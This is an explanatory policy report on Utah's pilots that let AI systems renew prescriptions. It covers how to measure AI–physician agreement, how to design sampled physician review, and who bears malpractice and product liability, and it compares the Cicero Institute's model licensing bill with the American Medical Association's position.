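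The number of cases reviewed matters more than the percentage. A service with 10,000 renewals a month gets 1,000 reviews from a 10% sample, enough to estimate its error rate fairly well. A service with 200 renewals gets only 20, and even if reviewers find no errors in them, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 14%. Utah could require review of 10% of renewals or 100 a month, whichever is greater, and services with fewer than 100 renewals would review them all.

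### Why high agreement can mislead

Most renewals are easy. If 97 of every 100 patients in a service can safely continue their drug, an AI that approves every request would agree with a careful physician 97% of the time. It would beat Nolla's 95% benchmark without assessing any of the requests, and it would approve renewals for the three patients who needed a physician.

Doctronic's results look better by this test. In the table of 100 requests, the AI and the physician agree in 85. An AI that approved everything would have agreed in 75. A common statistic called *Cohen's kappa* makes a similar comparison:

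$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, 0.85, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if the AI and the physician each kept their overall approval rates but decided independently. The physician would renew 75% of requests and the AI 72%, so *p*ₑ is 0.75 × 0.72 + 0.25 × 0.28, or 0.61. Kappa is then about 0.6, where zero means agreement no better than chance and one means perfect agreement. Doctronic's AI was clearly distinguishing between patients, which the agreement rate alone would not show.

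The physicians did not judge the cases independently, however. They saw the AI's recommendation, and TechTarget reports that they used information the AI had gathered to judge whether renewal was appropriate. If the AI never asked about a recent fall, the AI and the physician could both approve a blood thinner that the fall had made riskier, and the case would count as a success. Alan Smith, the chair of Utah's medical board, warned at its May meeting that patients can leave out parts of their medical history, deliberately or not.

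Doctronic's own comparison of its AI with clinicians shows how agreement can differ from correctness. The company summarized the study, *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor*, in its proposal, which is included in the agreement published by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The study covered 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, and its authors include both of Doctronic's founders. The AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of visits, and the treatment plans aligned in 99.2%.

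The two figures together mean that the AI and the clinician named different diagnoses in about 95 visits but had different plans in only four, so in about 90 visits they disagreed about the diagnosis and still proposed compatible treatment. This is plausible for minor illnesses, since rest and a painkiller suit many of them, but the researchers may also have been rather generous in counting plans as aligned. Either way, the 99.2% is weak evidence about patients whose treatment depends on the exact diagnosis.

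Expert reviewers examined the visits in which the AI and the clinician gave different diagnoses. They judged the AI superior in 36.1% of them, and the clinician superior or neither better in the rest. Counting every disagreement as an AI error would therefore have overstated Doctronic's errors. But the reported review covered only mismatched diagnoses, so a visit in which the AI and the clinician made the same mistake would still count as a match.

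The study is also an odd basis for the Utah pilot because it tested the diagnosis of new complaints, while the pilot's AI decides whether people can safely stay on drugs they already take. Nolla's claim that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's treatment recommendations in real cases is closer to the task its AI performs. But that figure also depends on whether the clinicians saw the recommendation before making their own judgment and how many of the cases were difficult.

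Very high agreement between an AI and its physician reviewers can be a warning sign. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck for the medical board, reports that clinicians agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as they agreed with each other. If two physicians working separately agree on 91% of renewals, an AI should not be able to agree with both of them 98% of the time. A company that reached 98% might have unusually easy cases, or its reviewers might be accepting whatever the AI proposed.

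### Better evidence for reducing review

The most useful change would be to have two physicians independently record their decisions in a random tenth of cases before seeing the AI's. The rate at which they agree with each other is a fair standard for the AI. If they agree with each other in 92% of cases and each agrees with the AI in 91%, the AI is performing much like another physician. If each agrees with the AI in only 80%, it isn't ready to work alone, even if reviewers who can see its answer agree with it 98% of the time. Nolla's two-physician rule could provide this evidence if each physician decides before seeing the AI's choice or the other physician's.

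Blinding doesn't reveal which questions the AI failed to ask. To find these omissions, a physician would have to call a small random sample of patients and take their histories again.

Reviewers should also spend more of their time on risky cases. Suppose 100 of the month's 1,000 renewals involve a blood thinner, a new symptom or conflicting records, and five of the seven dangerous renewals are among them. A simple random sample of 100 renewals would include 0.7 dangerous ones on average, with a 52% chance of including at least one. If physicians instead reviewed a random 70 from the risky group and 30 from the rest, the average would be about 3.6 and the chance of including at least one would be more than 99%.

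Physicians still need to review some routine cases, because the company may be wrong about which cases are risky. The company must then weight the results to estimate the overall error rate, since each routine case in the sample represents 30 patients and each risky one about 1.4. Some of Utah's rules already focus review on riskier cases. Nolla's final phase requires review of every reported adverse event and clinical disagreement, and Doctronic must analyze escalated cases every quarter. But the AI escalates cases in which it detects a problem, and the worst errors are more likely to be among the cases it approved.

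Even a perfect chart review can't show whether the patient got better. Doctronic must report adverse outcomes that it learns about, but a patient who faints from low blood pressure may tell a hospital but not the company. The agreement's additional measures for the final phase are patient satisfaction and speed, neither of which would reveal such an outcome. A company could message every patient after two weeks, then check the pharmacy record at 90 days to see if another clinician had stopped the drug or changed the dose. Nolla could ask for another photograph after a few months of treatment.

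Updating the AI creates another problem, because the evidence from earlier phases concerns the old version. Suppose an update raises the rate of serious errors to 3% in a service with 1,000 renewals a month. With a 10% sample, about 30 patients would receive a bad prescription in the first month, and reviewers who catch 65% of the errors they see would find about two. If physicians instead had to approve the first 250 renewals after the update, they would see seven or eight bad ones, stop about five before release, and know within about a week that something was wrong.

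Companies update their software often, so requiring full review after every update might keep them in the first phase indefinitely. They can limit the burden by first running each new version on stored cases and comparing its decisions with the old version's. A change to the wording of a greeting may need nothing more, while a new underlying model should go back to full review. In its care pathway pilots, such as Nolla's, Utah requires a return to full review after a critical system failure, data breach or severe adverse event, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy does not list a change of model among those triggers.

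### The medical board's objection

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. The board, which advises the state on physician licensing, had learned of the agreement only after the service launched. It argued that every refill requires a new clinical judgment about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Without that judgment, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

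The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and a physician was approving every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They invited the board to examine the data and future proposals. They also objected that 11 of the 14 members had signed the letter outside a public meeting. The board addressed this objection on May 21, when the members present voted unanimously to ratify the letter, according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026). Two public members explained there why they had not signed.

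A physician could still stop any renewal, which gave the state a good answer to the demand for immediate suspension. This did little to address the board's wider concern, because the first phase is meant to determine whether physicians can stop reviewing every renewal. However, human clinicians also often renew drugs with little fresh assessment, which weakens the board's argument.

The argument continued at a joint meeting on June 18. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that the Federation of State Medical Boards had written guidance on AI that assists clinicians, but not on AI that acts autonomously. James Sutton, a physician assistant on the board, complained that the discussion had started with how to do this instead of whether to do it. A week later, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

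### Critics outside the state

Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, criticized the contract in *JAMA Health Forum* for leaving Doctronic's accountability for injuries unclear. She also warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes an accepted tool without facing the same scrutiny again. That risk is a strong argument for tying each phase to a particular version of the software. The state now lists Mello as a member of its healthcare AI advisory group.

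Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in *Health Affairs* for a licensing framework for AI, TechTarget reports. A similar long-term model in the state's slides would have the FDA evaluate an AI's training, the state monitor it through a "digital residency", and the licensing division supervise it afterwards. A license would give regulators something lasting to suspend, whereas a pilot agreement expires. However, when regulators license a person, they assume the person will be much the same next year, and software may change more than that.

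Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, raised a different objection about Nolla in comments to ASCO AI in Oncology. She asked whether the acne system is a medical device that needed FDA review before the pilot began, a requirement that a state waiver could not excuse. The answer does not depend on the system's concordance rate. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the FDA has signaled it does not plan to intervene, so the question may have little practical effect on Doctronic for now. The consumer group Public Citizen wants federal regulators to act and opposes any autonomous renewal of prescriptions by AI.

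The state has made many changes since April. The medical board now has a working group that meets regularly with the Office, and outside evaluators approved by the Office will vet new proposals. Doctronic's list no longer includes flecainide or butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills. The state has also started independent checks of Doctronic's data and tightened its terms on medical records and liability. These changes address much of the complaint about how the pilot began, but the Office must still judge how good the AI has to be before physicians stop approving its renewals.

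### The case for access

Supporters argue that delay also harms patients. Doctronic's founders called the status quo "the biggest risk" in a blog post quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI*, because some patients go without medication while they wait for a renewal. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties have at least a partial shortage of primary care physicians. Dan Liljenquist of Intermountain Health, a large hospital system, expects up to 40% of today's providers to have retired by 2035, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). The state estimates that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate mental health care, which is its main reason for Legion's pilot.

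The need is real, but the benefit of these pilots is still uncertain. The founders cite the same estimate of deaths linked to missed medication as the state's memorandum. But people miss medication because of cost, side effects and forgetting as well as expired prescriptions, so faster renewals could prevent only some of those deaths. In its three-month update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had no robust evidence of benefit, only anecdotes about round-the-clock service, help in several languages and convenience for some pharmacists. The office also acknowledged in May that people who choose to use the service may differ from other patients.

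Price is a clearer advantage. Doctronic charges $4 for an AI renewal and $39 for a video visit with one of its physicians. A patient who can afford the visit saves $35 and perhaps some waiting by using the AI, while one who can't might otherwise go without her blood pressure tablets that month.

Physicians' workload won't fall as promised until they stop approving every case. At three minutes per review, 1,000 renewals take 50 hours of physician time in each of the first two phases. Reviewing a 10% sample in the final phase takes five hours. Saving those 45 hours is the strongest reason to move to the final phase, but the company's interest in saving them is also a reason for someone else to decide when that phase starts.

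## Who answers for the decision

When physicians review only a sample of a service's cases, most patients receive a diagnosis or prescription that no physician has seen. If one of these patients is harmed, she could sue the physician, the telehealth company or the AI's developer. No US court appears to have published a decision dividing liability among the three for an AI-drafted diagnosis in telehealth, so lawyers currently have to reason from rules that courts developed for human clinicians, hospitals and medical products.

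### Three kinds of claim

In an ordinary malpractice claim, the patient must show that the physician owed her a duty, fell below the standard of care and injured her as a result. *Vicarious liability* makes an employer pay for its employees' negligence at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Many telehealth physicians are independent contractors, whom this rule usually doesn't cover, but a patient may still win against the telehealth service if it led her to believe the physician worked for it. A company can also be negligent in its own right, for example by giving physicians too little time.

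*Product liability* covers injuries from defective products. A patient typically argues that the design was unsafe or the warnings inadequate. American courts have long hesitated to treat software as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over the design of Character Technologies' chatbot app proceed, but did not decide whether the company was liable. European law is clearer because the EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. The directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026.

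### The bladder infection case with four endings

In each version below, the 34-year-old woman has a kidney infection and ends up in hospital.

Suppose first that the note reads "fever: not asked", the AI proposes nitrofurantoin, and the physician approves it. A court would ask whether a careful physician would have found out about the fever, and whether the right treatment that day would have kept the woman out of hospital. The AI's recommendation is no defense for the physician, and a quota of 60 reviews an hour probably isn't one either. The quota would count against the company, though, which could be liable for its own negligence as well as the physician's.

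A plaintiff would argue that the developer's interview was defectively designed because it had no fixed question about fever, which would have been very easy to add. The developer could answer that a trained physician was shown a record without this information and approved the drug anyway. Courts generally excuse an earlier mistake because of a later person's mistake only if the later one was hard to foresee, and the experiments on automation bias make the physician's mistake easy to foresee. California's AB 2575, which was vetoed, would have barred the developer's defense in that state.

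Suppose the AI reports fever and flank pain and advises an examination that day. The physician attributes the pain to ordinary backache and prescribes nitrofurantoin instead. Even if the AI was right, that doesn't prove the physician was negligent, because a court judges her by what she knew and how a careful physician would have weighed it. But the rejected draft is in the record, and the patient's lawyer will show it to the jury. The physician's best evidence would be a specific reason for rejecting the draft, written at the time.

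The company could again be vicariously liable. If its tests had shown that this physician often rejected correct drafts, the woman could also argue that the company should have retrained the physician or taken her off the queue. Some companies may be tempted not to run such tests, but a company that never checked its reviewers would have trouble showing that it supervised them. The developer faces little risk of liability in this version unless the review screen made the warning easy to miss.

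In the third version, as in the earlier case, the AI prescribes at 9 a.m. under a state waiver and the physician steps in at 5 p.m., but this time the infection still puts the woman in hospital. A physician who acted carefully and promptly has a strong defense, because a bad outcome doesn't prove bad care. The woman has a better claim against the company, which chose to release prescriptions before review, or against the developer, whose software got the treatment wrong.

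Both would reply that eight hours made no difference. In most states, the woman must show that proper treatment would more likely than not have prevented the harm. Suppose prompt treatment would have left her with a 10% chance of going to hospital, and the delay raised it to 14%. The delay would then account for only 4 of every 14 hospital admissions, or 29%, so she would lose. Some states let patients recover for a *lost chance* of a better outcome, so she might receive part of her damages there.

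The case is hardest when no physician sees the output. A physician who has no contact with a patient may owe her no duty, and courts have disagreed about when remote supervision creates one. The woman could more plausibly sue the physician who wrote the protocol or designed the sampling, if a careful physician would have done that work differently.

Vicarious liability is also hard to apply here, because it normally requires a negligent person whose fault can be attributed to the company. A court could treat the AI's mistake as the company's own. A Canadian tribunal did something similar in 2024, when it rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its website chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to compensate a customer for the chatbot's wrong information about fares. That was a small consumer claim and doesn't bind American courts, which have yet to settle whether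 a company whose AI treats patients on its own must perform like a careful physician or only like a careful company.

The developer loses a useful defense in this version. Under the *learned intermediary* rule, the maker of a drug or device can usually meet its duty to warn patients by warning their physician. If there is no physician between the software and the patient, no one can pass the warning on. A company that built the AI it operates, such as Doctronic, would face the claims against both the operator and the developer.

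Contracts can then shift the cost to another party. Under an indemnification clause, one party promises to cover another's losses, so a clinic might have to pay for a defect in software it bought. The American Medical Association (AMA) published a liability framework in October that targets such clauses in vendors' contracts, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026).

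### How mock jurors judge disagreement with an AI

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked a representative sample of 2,000 US adults to judge a physician whose decision had harmed a patient. Each participant read one of four versions, in which an AI recommended either standard or unusual treatment and the physician either accepted or rejected the advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged physicians who accepted the advice more favorably than those who rejected it. When the AI recommended unusual care, physicians who rejected the advice had no similar advantage.

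Nitrofurantoin is standard care for a bladder infection, so a physician who approves the AI's draft prescribing it can defend her decision by citing both usual practice and the software's recommendation, even if she never checked for fever.

*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a radiologist's perceived liability rises after disagreeing with AI. The 1,334 participants read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The table gives the share who sided with the patient.

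| What the AI did | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI found it, radiologist rejected the finding | 72.9% | 78.7% |

The radiologist fared only slightly better after agreeing with a mistaken AI than with no AI, and the small differences could be due to chance. Disagreeing with a correct AI left the radiologist much worse off.

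A rough calculation suggests that fear of lawsuits could lead a physician to follow the AI when rejecting it would be better for the patient. Suppose that either she or the AI is right and that both mistakes would do equal harm. If she follows the AI and it is wrong, 50% of jurors side with the patient, and if she rejects it and it is right, 72.9% do. To minimize her legal risk, she should reject the AI only when she is more than 59% sure that it is wrong (72.9 divided by the sum of the two figures). With the lung cancer figures, the cut-off is 55%. If she cared only about the patient, she would reject it whenever she was more than 50% sure that it was wrong.

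That pressure to agree is modest, but it adds to the anchoring and hurry that already favor approval. Real juries also deliberate, hear experts and follow a judge's instructions, and most malpractice claims never reach a jury. The effect may be smaller in telehealth, where the dispute is over a patient's history instead of an image that jurors can look at with hindsight. A good defense lawyer can also reduce it by presenting the AI's error rates. In the brain-bleed case, participants sided with the patient less often when told those rates.

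### The named prescriber in Utah

A prescription ordinarily carries the name of a licensed prescriber, and software has no license. Doctronic's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy therefore provides for a human who serves only as the named prescriber for a renewal. The state promises not to enforce its rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against that person, but only if they do nothing else to facilitate the renewal and don't interact directly with the patient or another health care provider.

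The agreement waives no legal remedies for anyone harmed by Doctronic's AI, so patients can still sue. It makes the company fully responsible for monitoring and operating the service. The named prescriber is safe from discipline in Utah for lending her name, but she could still be sued for malpractice. The agreement also doesn't bind her malpractice insurer or the medical board of any other state where she is licensed.

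The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone". Like the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, this person absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over. A patient reading her pill bottle would assume that the physician named on it had decided she should have the drug. If the renewal turned out to be dangerous, she would naturally look to that physician first.

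The terms also discourage the physician from looking for problems and following up on them. If she notices an odd renewal and calls the patient, the call counts as direct interaction, and she may lose her protection for that case.

Defenders can answer that the AI's role is disclosed, because Doctronic must tell pharmacists that the renewal came from an AI. They can add that the state waived discipline because it would be unfair to punish a physician for a decision she didn't make. If she talks to the patient, she is practising medicine in the usual way, so the usual rules should apply. Politico reported in January 2026 that Doctronic had also obtained a malpractice policy covering its AI.

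This is a good answer on discipline but a less convincing one on malpractice, because a court could find that a physician who allows her name on a prescription owes a duty to the patient who takes it. No court appears to have ruled on the point. The agreement requires Doctronic to cover any losses of the two state agencies that signed it, but not those of the prescriber. Extending the clause to her would cost the state nothing. Naming the company on the prescription would be more honest, though it would probably require a change in the law.

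The provision matters most in the pilot's final phase. In the first phase, the physician approves each renewal and isn't just named as the prescriber, so the waiver for named prescribers probably doesn't cover her review.

### The proposal to license the company

*The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) is a model bill for state legislatures from the Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. It would let a company hold its own license to deliver care through AI. At the highest level, the AI could diagnose, treat and prescribe without a human supervising each case, though it could not prescribe controlled substances. Patients would first have to acknowledge that their care includes no routine human oversight.

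The institute argues that people will use AI for medical advice whatever legislatures do, so a state can only choose whether that happens inside or outside the health care system. It counts waiting times and clinician shortages as harms that delay prolongs. It also argues that medicine has usually advanced through supervised practice, citing telemedicine, nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

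The bill provides for liability when no physician sees the AI's output. Under the bill, a patient who reasonably relies on a licensed service has a provider–patient relationship with it, with the resulting duties and civil liability. The AI's care must match that of a prudent human in the same specialty. The woman with the kidney infection could bring something close to an ordinary malpractice claim against the company, without having to argue about whether software is a product.

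The company would have to carry malpractice insurance and a bond of at least $50,000. The bill's example of insurance coverage is $1 million per claim and $3 million in total, which are limits for a single physician. An AI service with 10,000 visits a month has 120,000 a year. If one in 1,000 led to a serious injury, $3 million would come to $25,000 for each of the 120 injured patients. Under the bill, regulators must take the number of patients into account, so the required coverage could be much higher.

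The other terms are more generous to companies:

- New licenses are provisional for at least two years, and during that time the bill caps damages for pain and other non-economic losses. The cap doesn't apply to gross negligence, and patients can still recover medical bills and lost wages in full. A cap of this kind falls hardest on people with low earnings, who have few wages to claim.
- If the state doesn't decide on an application within 90 days, or 120 with an ethics review, the company receives a provisional license on its own sworn statement that it meets the requirements. That license lasts up to 90 days.
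- A rule that materially restricts what these companies may do needs a two-thirds vote of an advisory board, as well as substantial evidence of a risk to patients.
- Companies must keep a copy of each version of their system for two years so that regulators can replay a decision. The duty doesn't extend to parts they can't access, such as another firm's language model. In a service built on such a model, that could be the part that made the mistake.

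Each company must appoint a physician as medical director, but the appointment alone doesn't make her liable for the AI's outputs. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) objects that this shields the only physician in the structure, while software makes the decision and the license binds a company. This slightly overstates her protection, since she could still have to answer for a careless protocol she wrote. Her role is also more substantial than that of Utah's named prescriber, because she oversees the service's scope, safety protocols and escalation.

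People can and do sue the makers of unregulated consumer apps, as the case against OpenAI over medication advice shows, although the Cicero Institute claims in a separate summary that the bill would give patients a recourse that doesn't exist against such apps. The bill would add a clear duty and an insurer able to pay.

Some supporters of autonomous care even argue that involving a physician makes care worse. TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* quotes a viewpoint in *JAMA* predicting that AI alone will probably outperform both physicians alone and physicians working with AI in the thinking parts of medicine. The investor Vinod Khosla and the chief executive of Curai Health, who co-wrote the viewpoint, stand to gain if the prediction comes true. The prediction is plausible, since several experiments have found that AI alone did better than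 physicians who used it. But a more accurate system would still injure some patients, and its accuracy doesn't determine who compensates them.

### The American Medical Association's position

In June 2026, the AMA's House of Delegates adopted the principle that AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker, according to the AMA. In November, the House adopted further policy, which the AMA presented under the headline "Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI".

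*Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026), a resolution from March, proposed that the AMA draft model laws declaring that AI may not substitute for a physician in prescribing or managing care, and preventing the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licenses for AI. It cites the Cicero bill and Doctronic's pilot among its reasons, but most of its reasoning comes from the AMA's standing policies, which it reprints. Under these policies, a qualified human should, with few exceptions, be able to intervene in a medical decision, and "qualified" means a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI. The greater the possible harm, the earlier that physician should exercise judgment.

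The standing policy assigns liability to whoever is best placed to know the risks and prevent the harm. Developers of autonomous clinical AI must accept liability for its failures and misdiagnoses and carry insurance. If an organization requires physicians to use a system in a way that stops them from preventing harm, that organization should bear the liability. Under this approach, Utah's named prescriber would bear little or no liability, because she has neither the information nor the opportunity to stop a bad renewal.

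The October documents apply the same idea to newer systems. Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, describes a non-binding framework in which AI is given clinical authority based on evidence and keeps it based on performance. The framework uses "licensure" to mean permission to perform a defined clinical function. Nonalgorithmic quotes a footnote stating that this is not a license to practise medicine. The liability brief holds developers responsible for what they build, health systems for how they deploy it, and physicians for the judgment they can "meaningfully exercise".

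The AMA and the Cicero Institute both want evidence before an AI system is allowed to act autonomously, and both want the company behind such a system to carry insurance. They disagree about whether that company can take the physician's place as the patient's provider, and about who should set the limits on what it does. Under the AMA's model, the patient has a harder case when no physician was involved, because she may have to prove that the software was defective instead of that her treatment was careless.

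The AMA's newest liability policy has a different weakness. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that on November 9 the delegates resolved to seek laws protecting physicians who decline to use an AI tool or follow its recommendation. Such laws would counter the penalty that mock jurors impose for disagreeing with AI. But unconditional protection could also cover the physician who dismissed a correct warning about flank pain. A narrower law could establish that rejecting an AI's advice is not in itself evidence of negligence, while leaving the standard of care in place.

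Each side accuses the other of protecting its own income. In an Associated Press story published by KSL, Adam Meier, Cicero's director for health policy, attributed the resistance mainly to economic fears among doctors and other health workers. Nonalgorithmic replies that the bill's damages cap and two-thirds rule plainly serve AI companies. Both are probably right about the other's motives, which is a reason to judge the proposals by the damages an injured patient could recover under each.

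### The state of the bills

No state appears to have enacted the Cicero bill. Legislators introduced earlier versions in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, and neither passed, according to Nonalgorithmic. A text from the Iowa Legislature uses the institute's license category almost word for word. The institute posted a revised version in September that keeps the autonomous license, the damages cap and the two-thirds rule. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which circulates model laws among state legislators, lists the *Clinical AI Services Act* as a member's draft that is not yet official model policy.

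States have mostly moved towards more human oversight. According to a count cited in KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026), legislatures in 30 states passed 115 AI measures in 2026, and human oversight of health care AI was among the most common subjects. But the Associated Press reports that Texas and Wyoming are following Utah in waiving some rules for AI. Autonomous services could therefore spread through pilots without any new license.

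The Healthy Technology Act of 2025 (H.R. 238) would make it possible for AI to prescribe drugs. It lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent* describes a rival proposal for a national Office of Clinical AI Oversight within the Department of Health and Human Services, which would license and supervise clinical AI. KFF considers the new Congress less likely to broadly override state AI laws, since many Democrats have opposed doing so without federal rules in place. The next attempts to license autonomous care will therefore probably come in the state legislatures' 2027 sessions.
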